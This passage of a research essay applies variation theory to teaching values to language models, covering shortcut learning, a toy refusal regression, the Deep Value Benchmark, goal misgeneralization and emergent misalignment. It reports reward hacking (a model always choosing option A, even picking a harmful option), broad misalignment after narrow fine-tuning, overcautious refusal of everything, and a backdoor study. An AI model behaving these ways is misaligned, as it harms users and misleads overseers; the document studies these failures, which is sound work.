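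In the first experiment, 92 fourth-graders at a top primary school in Beijing studied one of three packets for 40 minutes and, after a short break, took a test marked out of 51. Adjusted for scores before the lesson, the average was 40.9 for pupils with the full packet, 37.6 for those with the partial packet and 35.6 for those with the third. The difference between the full packet and the third was statistically significant and fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation. The other two differences were not significant. The result supports the approach as a whole but leaves the value of the incorrect lines uncertain. Those lines distinguish the full packet from the partial one and are the study's clearest use of contrast.

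The second experiment involved 90 fourth-graders and 94 sixth-graders at another Beijing school. The fourth-graders again scored higher with the full packet than with the third one, with adjusted scores of 36.7 and 28.6. The sixth-graders, who had already learned part of the topic, averaged between 42.9 and 43.7 with every packet. Guo and Pang had predicted this, and they suggest that the older pupils had already noticed aspects such as the corner, so the comparisons that taught these no longer helped them.

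A pupil's overall knowledge may not be the best guide to what will help her. The fourth-graders in the first experiment scored 23.6 before the lesson, not far below the sixth-graders' 27.0, yet the full packet helped them. Perhaps the two groups had noticed different aspects of an altitude, which a total score would not show.

The full packet also contained more examples than the others. In a pilot study, Guo and Pang had tried to equalize the numbers by replacing the incorrect lines with more correct ones, but these had different orientations and so taught pupils something else. This problem is hard to avoid because any added example varies in some respect. Some of the full packet's advantage may therefore come from having more examples, or from showing pupils incorrect lines before a test that asked them to recognize such lines.

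### The experiment on equations

Guo, Yang and Ding (2013), in *Effects of example variability and prior knowledge*, applied the same approach to algebra, with an unwelcome result. Their 263 seventh-graders in Xiamen, China, had learned to solve equations such as 3(x + 8) = 30 by multiplying out the brackets first. A shortcut is to divide both sides by 3, which gives x + 8 = 10. The researchers chose two critical aspects, the type of equation and the method of solving it, and had pupils compare pairs of worked solutions in three sessions on consecutive days. Some pairs differed only in type, some only in method, and others in both.

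According to the theory, the best plan is to vary the types, then the methods, then both together. The choice of plan made no difference for the 59 percent of pupils who had used a shortcut at least once in the test beforehand. The others, about 27 pupils in each group, did worst with the plan that should have worked best. The table gives these pupils' average scores afterwards for solving equations and for "flexibility", which mainly meant knowing and judging different methods.

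| Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Solving equations (of 7) | Flexibility (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| types | methods | both at once | 3.67 | 10.00 |
| methods | methods | both at once | 4.26 | 12.43 |
| types | types | both at once | 4.38 | 12.19 |
| types | methods | one at a time | 4.54 | 12.18 |

The first group did significantly worse than each of the other groups on both measures, after adjustment for earlier scores. The groups did not differ on a third measure, which tested conceptual knowledge.

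Guo and colleagues suggest that one session was too short for pupils to discern an aspect, so the first group was overwhelmed when both changed together. This could explain why the last group did better, since it never faced both changes at once, but it doesn't fit the third group well. Those pupils never compared methods separately, so they should have been the least prepared for the methods in session 3. They still scored about two points higher than the first group on a measure that was mostly about methods. Two sessions on one aspect may have been less confusing than a new kind of comparison every day.

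The study shows that separating critical aspects and then combining them can be worse than a simpler plan, even for pupils who have not yet noticed one of the aspects. It does not show that separating them is useless, because it had no group in which both aspects changed from the first day. If lack of time explains the result, the theory needs a way to determine how much time is enough.

### Evidence from outside the theory

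Apart from Ki's thesis, all the experiments above that favour the theory had Marton or Pang as an author. Neither was an author of the equations study. Their involvement in the positive results makes evidence from people with no stake in the theory more valuable. It doesn't make those results wrong, and random assignment in the auction game and the triangle study protects against some kinds of bias.

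Some of the evidence comes from research on mathematics teaching by the psychologists Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star, which Guo and colleagues summarize. Pupils who compared two different solutions to the same equation, a form of contrast, learned more than pupils who studied the solutions one at a time or compared different equations solved in the same way. A later study by Rittle-Johnson, Star and a colleague found that the benefit depended on prior knowledge, though in the opposite direction from the triangle study. Pupils who knew more benefited from comparing methods, while those who knew less did better studying one example at a time or comparing types of equation. Possibly a contrast helps only when the learner can follow both of the things she is comparing and has not already noticed the difference between them.

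Reviews of many experiments also suggest that comparison is useful, but they don't always support the emphasis on difference. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases beat other kinds of teaching by about half a standard deviation on average. Learners gained more when the teacher asked them to look for similarities, which conflicts with Marton's advice. Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity Matters*, found that interleaving, or mixing examples of different categories instead of showing one category at a time, improved learning by 0.42 standard deviations overall, and by more when the categories resembled each other. This fits the theory, since similar categories provide a more constant background for the differences between them. But interleaving made learning worse when the materials were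 words.

Research on speech has tested variation in irrelevant features more directly. Teachers of foreign sounds often use highly varied recordings, hoping that learners will find what the recordings have in common. Perrachione, Lee and colleagues (2011) trained people to use pitch in a foreign language and found that highly varied recordings helped only those who were already good at perceiving pitch. The others did worse with these recordings than with less varied ones, and changes from one trial to the next harmed their learning most. This resembles the auction game, in which irrelevant differences between goods kept many pupils from noticing what mattered. It also gives some support to the recommended order, in which other features vary after the learner has discerned the aspect to be learned.

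Two further studies point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. Chang and Bowles (2015) found that beginners learned Mandarin tones less well in two-syllable words, where the sound of each tone varies more, than in one-syllable words. However, two-syllable words also gave them more to remember. In *The effect of speech variability*, Mandarin speakers learned Cantonese tones from recordings with high or low variability. High variability improved their pronunciation of only two tones, the low level and the mid level. Other studies conflict on who benefits from varied examples. According to Guo and colleagues' review, one study found that pupils with little prior knowledge needed very different examples, others found that similar examples suited them better, and another found that prior knowledge made no difference.

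Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "variability". In *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) distinguish four meanings: how many examples there are, how much they differ, how many situations they come from, and how they are ordered and spaced in time. They conclude that more variability tends to make learning harder at first but leads to better generalization.

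If that is right, the timing of the tests is a problem for these experiments. The triangle study tested pupils five minutes after the lesson, and the studies with the auction game and the face mask texts tested immediately afterwards. An early test favours whatever makes learning easy at first, which may be a constant background. Marton and Pang mention Learning Studies in which pupils did better on a later test than on the first one, but a lasting improvement in one group doesn't rule out that a comparison group would have caught up. Researchers could check this by testing both auction groups again a month later, using markets that neither group had seen.

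## What does the theory predict for a statistical learner?

Variation theory is about how people learn, so anyone who applies it to a neural network has to infer what it predicts. Some parts of the theory should hold for any learner. If a value and a surface feature always occur together, the examples give no way to distinguish them. Other parts, such as the advice to start with contrast, rest on claims about human attention and may not apply to a network.

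A few researchers have already applied the theory to machines. In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite labelled sentences so that the label changed but a pattern in the wording stayed the same. For example, a restaurant review about prices would become a review about something else that still contained a phrase like "budget-friendly menu". In tests on three text classification tasks, this as much as doubled performance when there were fewer than 70 labelled examples, and the benefit shrank as the number grew. The result is encouraging, but sorting reviews by topic is very different from learning honesty. A simple calculation gives a better idea of which parts of the theory should carry over.

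### The shop assistant as a regression

A linear regression multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the shop assistant is a regression with two features. The value feature, v, is 1 if a request is misleading and 0 if it is honest. The tone feature, t, is 3 if a request is formal and 0 if it is casual. Tone is larger because it is probably easier to pick up than a lie. The output should be 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply":

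output = c + a·v + b·t

The casual honest requests have v = 0 and t = 0, and the right output is 0, so the constant c must be 0. Fitting the formal misleading requests then requires a + 3b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights a and b satisfy this. With a = 1 and b = 0, the assistant refuses to mislead, and with a = 0 and b = 1/3, it refuses formal requests.

A common choice is the pair of weights with the lowest a² + b². Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, reaches the same answer here if both weights start at zero. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the features, so b is always three times a. The result is a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

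A casual misleading request now gets an output of 0.1, and a formal honest one gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the assistant refuses whenever the output is above 0.5, its refusals depend only on tone. Tone is three times as large as the value but has nine times the influence, because its size both increases its weight and multiplies that weight.

The table shows how other training examples change the result.

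| Training examples | Constant | Contribution of value | Contribution of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal misleading (refuse), casual honest (comply) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, on many topics | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The first set, plus formal honest (comply) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first set, plus casual misleading (refuse) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal misleading only (refuse) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Varying the topic doesn't help if each topic comes with both kinds of request. Every new topic repeats the condition a + 3b = 1, so the weights don't change.

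Adding a single formal honest request moves all the weight from formality to the value. This request differs from a formal misleading one only in honesty, and its correct output is 0, so 3b must be 0.

One example is enough only because this regression has to fit every example exactly. A more realistic version minimizes the sum of the squared errors and the squared weights, so it can fit a few examples badly if that keeps the weights small. With a very large number of confounded examples and k matched contrasts, the contribution of tone is 0.9 / (1 + 0.9k), which is 0.47 after one contrast and 0.09 after ten. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression that works on a similar principle to explain how clean data can strengthen a hidden backdoor.

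The last row of the table corresponds to the child who has met dogs but no other animals. If every example is a refusal, the regression can set the constant to 1 and both weights to 0, and it then refuses everything. (The preference for small weights usually doesn't apply to the constant.) Adding casual misleading requests would not help, because refusing everything fits those too. This result matches Marton and Pang's claim that examples which all share a meaning cannot teach that meaning. Gemini 3 Flash, which learned to ask for clarification even about 1+1, may have had the same problem.

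### Does contrast deserve priority?

Variation theory gives contrast priority over the generalization pattern, but the regression does not once the data contain some requests that the assistant should accept. The fourth row of the table adds a casual misleading request, which the assistant should still refuse. This request follows the generalization pattern because it has the same value as the formal misleading requests but a different tone. It requires a = 1, and so b = 0, which separates the two features exactly as well as the matched contrast did. The formula for k contrasts also holds here.

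A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the casual misleading request also forms a contrast with the casual honest requests already in the data, because they share a tone and differ in honesty. Any three of the four combinations of tone and honesty include one pair that shows contrast and one that shows the generalization pattern, so neither pattern can be added here without the other. The remaining disagreement is whether it matters which examples the learner compares, and in what order. These choices don't affect the regression, which only adds up the errors.

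Two changes to the regression make the patterns unequal, and each favors a different pattern. The first lets the assistant also learn a rule about the combination of features, by adding a third feature that is 1 when a request is both formal and misleading, and 0 otherwise. After the matched contrast, the smallest weights give 0.5 to the value and 0.5 to the combination, so a casual misleading request gets an output of 0.5 and the assistant is undecided. Training on the casual misleading request instead puts all the weight on the value. With the third feature, the generalization pattern works better because it rules out "refuse only if both formal and misleading", which the matched contrast leaves open.

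The second change adds more surface features. Suppose the misleading requests are also longer and more polite than the honest ones, and that length, politeness and tone all have size 3. The value then contributes only 1/28 of the output. Adding a misleading request that differs only in tone raises this only to 1/19, because length and politeness are still confounded with the value. But one matched contrast, an honest request that is as formal, long and polite as the misleading ones, moves all the weight to the value.

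A misleading request that is casual, short and blunt would do the same, but to write it the developer has to know every surface feature that needs to change. With a matched contrast, she only has to change the honesty of the request. This seems the best reason to favour contrast when training a model, and it doesn't depend on what learners can notice. It does depend on the edit changing nothing else. If honest versions tend to be shorter, length is still confounded with honesty.

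*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a tool for teaching a model and its user in parallel, and interprets variation theory as requiring both kinds of variation. The regression supports using both kinds better than it supports a general preference for contrast.

### What makes a feature large?

The result depends heavily on the sizes 1 and 3, which are invented. For a network, the closest equivalent to size is how easily the network can use a feature.

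Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and they varied it directly. They generated data with two features that each predicted the right label 90 percent of the time, then made one of them larger. Networks relied more on the larger feature. If it was large enough, they did so even when it was the less reliable of the two. Similarly, an image classifier called ResNet-18 favoured the bigger shape in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label.

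In one respect these results are worse than the regression suggests, because a network may go on favouring tone after the examples have shown that tone is unreliable. In the regression, size matters because the two features always coincide. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features often disagreed, so there was enough information to work out how predictive each one was. Linear models mostly got this right, but networks with a single layer of nonlinear units did not, and deeper networks were more biased.

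Even linear models risk relying on a shortcut when exceptions to it are rare. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data in which most examples follow a shortcut, such as photos of birds where 95 percent of the waterbirds appear in front of water. They proved that such networks learn the features of the larger groups faster. These features also have more influence on the output after training if examples within each group vary. A network can learn the exceptions in its training data almost perfectly and still get new exceptions wrong. So if a developer adds some matched contrasts to the training data, the model may get them all right without having learned the value.

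For a language model, size also depends on earlier training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two older OpenAI models prompts whose examples fitted two rules equally well. On tasks about pairs of sentences, davinci tended to follow shallow features, such as how many words the sentences shared, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the meaning.

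The regression can also represent earlier training. Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.5 on the value and none on tone, and fine-tuning makes the smallest change that fits the confounded examples. The value then contributes 0.55 and tone 0.45, so the assistant refuses casual misleading requests and accepts formal honest ones. Its behavior is narrowly correct, even though it was trained on the same data that led the first assistant to follow tone. This is one way to understand the suggestion that learners bring contrasts from memory.

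### Fitting equally well, generalizing differently

In the regression, the weights show which rule the assistant follows, but this is much harder to see in a large network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and that this difference in internal structure determines how each behaves on other data.

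They also give a formula for how long their idealized learner goes on favouring a simple rule over a more accurate one. The simple rule wins as long as

n / log n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss)

where n is the number of examples and loss is the average error per example. Suppose one request in a thousand contradicts the tone rule, each mistake costs one unit of loss, and the honesty rule is more complex by one unit. The simple rule then wins until there are about 9,100 examples, which would include about nine that contradict it. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how complex honesty is for a language model. But they suggest that a few contrasts might have no visible effect at first and a large effect once there are enough of them, whereas in the regression the effect is gradual.

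### How many environments does a learner need?

Developers rarely know all the surface features that might be confounded with a value, so they cannot always write the right contrast. They can instead collect data from several environments, which are sources where surface features correlate with the right answer to different degrees. In the shop, each member of staff who writes requests could be an environment. One might be formal only when asking the assistant to mislead someone, while another might always be formal.

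*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a training method based on this idea. The method looks for features whose best use is the same in every environment. Honesty should meet this condition, but tone should not. Each new environment should rule out some of the remaining wrong solutions. The paper's theorem requires very many environments, but two were often enough in its experiments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many environments the method needs in a model where each input combines features that always relate to the answer in the same way with misleading features, whose relation to it varies. When the combination is linear, the method succeeds if there are more environments than misleading features. With the same number or fewer, a solution that uses misleading features has a lower training error than the correct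 one, so the method will favour it. If tone, length, politeness and language were all misleading, the shop would need at least five members of staff with suitably different habits, even with unlimited data from each.

The number of environments needed depends on the method. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm for which, in a similar model, this number grows only logarithmically with the number of misleading features.

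When the combination is nonlinear, as it surely is in text, Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result. They construct a solution that matches the correct one on nearly all the training data but relies on misleading features in any environment different enough from the training ones. If those features' correlation with the right answer is reversed there, the solution is almost always wrong. The only protection they identify is training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones, and in that case ordinary training would do about as well. Their proof shows that such a solution exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

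### What if training never varies something?

The environments above vary features that are confounded with the value. Other features never change during training. For example, Claude 4's harmlessness data included no tools. This doesn't cause a problem in the regression, because a feature that is always 0 has no effect on the fit and keeps its starting weight. What the assistant learned about honesty therefore applies in full when tools appear.

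This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how simple networks behave outside the range of their training data. They proved that a very wide two-layer network will learn a linear rule correctly everywhere if its training examples extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one dimension was held constant during training. They note that this condition is stricter than the one for linear regression because a network can represent many more rules. Confounded data also fail to meet the condition because some combinations of features are missing, as when every camel in a set of photos is in a desert.

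The proof covers one common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the result as established but warns that it does not automatically extend to the smoother types that developers use in practice. The result is still a reason to treat variation theory's constant background as only a first step. If training ended there, a network might behave unpredictably when the background changed.

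### Inferring what an agent wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related problem, the learner observes an agent, usually called the expert, and infers the reward that the agent is trying to obtain. A reward plays much the same role as a value because it determines what the agent does in many situations.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. More observations in the same maze would not show which is true, but moving the walls does. In one version, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

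They then ask how many environments an observer needs if she can design them freely. In their procedure, she first has the agent choose between pairs of states and discards the state the agent likes less in each pair. Many pairs fit into one experiment, so she can find the best of 1,000 states in about ten experiments, and the worst by a similar search. She then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. The total number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. The first stage closely resembles contrast, but the observer chooses it because it is informative, not to draw attention to anything.

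No observer can tell whether every reward has been doubled or increased by ten, but this ambiguity is harmless because neither change affects the agent's behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that other ambiguities are harmful. They list what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data of various types, and prove that a reward learned in one environment can be practically unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences. A model could match the expert perfectly in chats and still have learned nothing reliable about what to do with tools. The paper suggests that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity.

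Their strong result assumes that a reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If it depends only on the current state and the action, the results are more encouraging. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of whether two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if two environments differ enough, a reward that explains the experts' behaviour in both will transfer to any other environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that choosing the environments well can greatly reduce the data needed. Their algorithm tries each available environment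 once, then repeatedly picks the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally good reward.

Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of environments can fully determine the reward if some variable changes independently of what the agent does. An agent that likes sunshine but can't affect the weather behaves like one that doesn't care about it. The same should be true of values. Examples can show whether a model cares about something, or teach it to, only if they include situations where its choice affects that thing.

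These theorems assume an expert that acts almost optimally for a single fixed reward. Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations doesn't involve inferring a reward, so the theorems show what an ideal observer could learn from the examples, not what the model will learn. They are most useful as negative results. If even an ideal observer could not identify the value from the examples, any success in learning it must come from the model's defaults.

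### Where the analogy between pupil and network is weak

The most important difference is that a pupil must discern an aspect before she can use it, whereas the regression receives both features from the start and only has to weight them. Variation theory is mainly about how the pupil comes to discern the aspect. A pretrained language model is probably somewhere between the two. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa language models on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining but needed far more pretraining data before they preferred them to superficial ones. If honesty is like grammar in this respect, a pretrained model can already tell honest requests from misleading ones, and training only has to make it act on the difference. "Critical aspect" would then not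 be quite the right term for what the model lacks.

Pupils also compare examples, and can think about how a triangle differs from the square next to it. In fine-tuning, each example produces its own adjustment to the model's parameters, and the training procedure adds these adjustments up. The effect of a matched pair comes from this sum, whether or not the two examples appear together. The model processes examples in a prompt together, however, so it could compare them.

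For people, limited attention is another reason to keep the background constant, and it may explain part of the auction game's result. The regression predicts that, with enough examples, irrelevant variation is harmless unless it is confounded with the value. A large network probably behaves more like the regression here than like a ten-year-old, but this is a guess.

The theory is easier to apply to models than to pupils in one respect. A pupil can notice a value without coming to care about it, but fine-tuning acts on behaviour directly, so any feature the model picks up affects what it does.

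### Five predictions

Variation theory and the regression agree on some of the following predictions and disagree on others. All of the predictions are inferences that could turn out to be false.

1. **Confounding.** If a value and a surface feature always coincide in training, a model will often follow the surface feature when the two come apart, and more data of the same kind will not change this. The Deep Value Benchmark is designed to test for this. The prediction fails if models reliably follow the value anyway, which would suggest that pretraining has already made values the larger features.

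2. **Matched contrast.** Replacing a small share of confounded examples with matched contrasts will improve behaviour on new cases much more than adding the same number of confounded ones. The benefit should be small if the data already separate the two features. Variation theory also predicts that contrasts will beat an equal number of examples that keep the value the same and vary the surface feature. The simple regression predicts a tie.

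3. **Varied circumstances.** A value will carry over to new settings along the dimensions that training varied, and less reliably along those it held constant. Varying the topic should therefore do little for a model that has never had tools. If behaviour transfers equally well to every new setting, the regression is right that constant features are harmless, and the results on extrapolation matter less than they seem to.

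4. **Explanation.** According to variation theory, telling a learner about an aspect is no substitute for meeting variation in it, so explanations alone should achieve little. The regression suggests something milder. If an explanation makes the value feature easier to use, it acts like an increase in size. Raising the value from 1 to 3 would bring its contribution from 0.1 to 0.5, and raising it to 9 would bring it to 0.9. Explanations should then help most when the model already has the concept, and combining them with contrasts should work better than either alone.

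5. **Order.** Variation theory predicts that the same examples will teach more in the recommended order, which starts with contrasts. In the regression, order makes no difference once training has gone through the examples enough times. Language models often see each fine-tuning example only a few times, so order could matter for a reason unrelated to the theory, such as later examples having more influence. A fair test would compare several orders of the same examples, including the reverse of the recommended one.

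## What do models learn when a value and a surface feature always coincide?

When examples leave open whether a value or a surface feature matters, language models often follow the surface feature, as the regression predicts. The most direct evidence comes from prompting rather than training. Experiments that train models on confounded data only partly support this pattern. Some models tend not to follow the surface feature, and fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples can teach a model something much broader than the examples require.

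### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with nearly the same structure as the shop assistant example. A model reads a list of choices that an imaginary user made between two AI agents. In one list, about agents for legal work, the user always chooses an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. Avoiding harm is the value, and the frequency of updates is the surface feature. The model then predicts the user's choice in a new case, where the agent that avoids harm gives few updates and the agent that corrects past errors gives frequent ones.

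| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | avoids harm, frequent updates (chosen) | corrects errors, few updates (rejected) |
| Test | avoids harm, few updates | corrects errors, frequent updates |

The Deep Value Generalization Rate is the share of test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's preferred value. A model scores 1 if it always follows the value, 0 if it always follows the surface feature, and about 0.5 if it guesses.

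Six of the eleven values are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice. The other five, such as respect for tradition, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers generated surface features with a language model and kept 20 that people had rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. They combined values and surface features in 400 ways across eight fields, including healthcare and customer service. For each combination, they gave a model 5, 20 or 40 examples and then one test question.

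The nine models followed the value in 30 percent of cases on average, and every one scored below 50 percent. As the regression predicts, the number of examples made practically no difference. The rate was 31 percent with the fewest examples and 30 percent with 20 or 40.

The table gives each model's rate when asked to reason step by step, when given the ordinary prompt, and when explicitly told to go by the user's underlying values. The models with the highest rates under the ordinary prompt come first.

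| Model | Asked to reason step by step | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow underlying values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 23% | 27% |

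Larger models did slightly worse overall, but not consistently. The smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons between models of the same family. It seems safer to conclude that size did not help than that it hurt performance.

The values themselves mattered more. Models followed respect for tradition in 51 percent of cases and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in 42 percent. Honesty was one of the two values they followed least.

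### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

The examples support both readings equally, so neither answer to a test question is strictly wrong. A user who has chosen frequent updates forty times may simply like frequent updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this, so they don't expect a perfect score, and they suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Still, an observer with no preference for either reading would score about 50 percent, so a score of 30 percent shows a default in favour of surface features.

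The explicit instruction was meant to remove the ambiguity, but it raised the average only to 33 percent. This weakens the objection considerably but doesn't fully answer it, because the model still had to work out which feature counted as the underlying value. The difference between a value and a surface feature is not always obvious. For example, one of the eleven values is that an agent should improve itself, and one of the surface features is whether an agent adapts to its user.

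Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25 percent. The models' explanations often mentioned the surface features, so writing an explanation may have given these features more weight. But the prompt called for only 50 words of reasoning, and models trained to reason at length might behave differently.

People might also follow the surface feature, but the researchers did not give them the reversed test. They did tell people which value a user preferred and ask which option the user would choose, and 91 percent of the answers matched the value. Language models scored 95 percent on the same task, so they can evidently identify an option that expresses a named value. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble inferring a user's values from their choices. The models may instead detect both the value and the surface feature but rely more on the surface feature.

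The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and results for later models don't seem to have been published. Models have become far more capable since then. Larger models in this group didn't do better, so greater capability might not raise the rate, but changes in how developers train models could have raised or lowered it.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark involves no training. It measures what a model infers about a user, and a model that misjudges a user's values could still be honest itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues reply that many people use models without further training, and that the benchmark reveals leanings the models acquired from their original data. They leave fine-tuning to future work.

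### Training on confounded answers

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on confounded examples, though the subject was school mathematics rather than values. They used reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice problems in which the right answer was always option A. A model could earn the full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the trained models on 135 new problems with the right answers in random positions.

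Many models learned to choose A. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose it 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the problems right, about what guessing would give. The same model trained on problems with shuffled answers chose A 33 percent of the time and got 67 percent right. But larger Qwen2.5 models still solved the problems after training on the confounded version.

Some of the models that did take the shortcut still worked out the right number, then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 19 percent of the test problems according to an automatic check for the right number, and on 66 percent according to a language model that judged the reasoning. The exact rate is uncertain because the two measures differ so much, but both show that a model can have the information it needs and not act on it. A model might fail to act on honesty in the same way.

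The habit of choosing A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. When given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it picked the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This result comes from a single prompt, but it suggests that a meaningless surface feature can override a preference from earlier training. Further training with shuffled answers restored some models, while others kept much of the habit.

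### CoinRun

Researchers studied the same problem in video games before language models became the main concern. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An algorithm generated its training levels with varied layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end.

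*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere, so the variation doesn't have to cover every position.

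The original agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59 percent of levels where it was placed randomly, though the agent may often have run into it by accident. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of an agent of this kind and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had never learned to pick out the coin, which would make the coin close to a critical aspect in Marton's sense, whereas the models that chose A could still solve the problem.

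The number of separating examples an agent needs depends on the game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

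The same researchers tried a method that looks for levels where the agent earns much less than it could and trains the agent on those more often. Its strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. That version required the best possible score for each level, which a developer would rarely know, and correct rewards in the levels that separated the goals.

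Researchers cannot easily predict which feature an agent will follow. In one of the 2021 experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes.

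Their agents' choices were nevertheless consistent. Brown and Young fitted a ranking of objects to some of each agent's choices, and the ranking correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in other pairings about 90 percent of the time. These agents had only ever trained with one object in the maze, so they had never been directly taught how to choose between two. The preferences that models default to when their training data are confounded may therefore be consistent enough to measure, even if they are hard to guess.

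### When narrow examples teach something broad

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Such a model may endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, also cause this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to cause it.

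In two control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the broad effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. In the second control, the model still learned to write insecure code, but doing so no longer suggested an intention to harm the user. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the assistant, not on the code alone.

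In the original data, every answer is bad. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly" fit these examples equally well, and no example shows where the bad behaviour should stop. Similarly, the regression trained only on refusals had no examples showing where to stop refusing, and it learned to refuse everything.

How many distinct examples this takes is not well established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to reflect a lack of data, but this minimum is a precaution rather than a measured threshold. The effect also clearly depends on which examples are used, so a count alone is not enough to predict it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20 percent of the bad examples could lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers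 removed.

### How far the bad behaviour spreads

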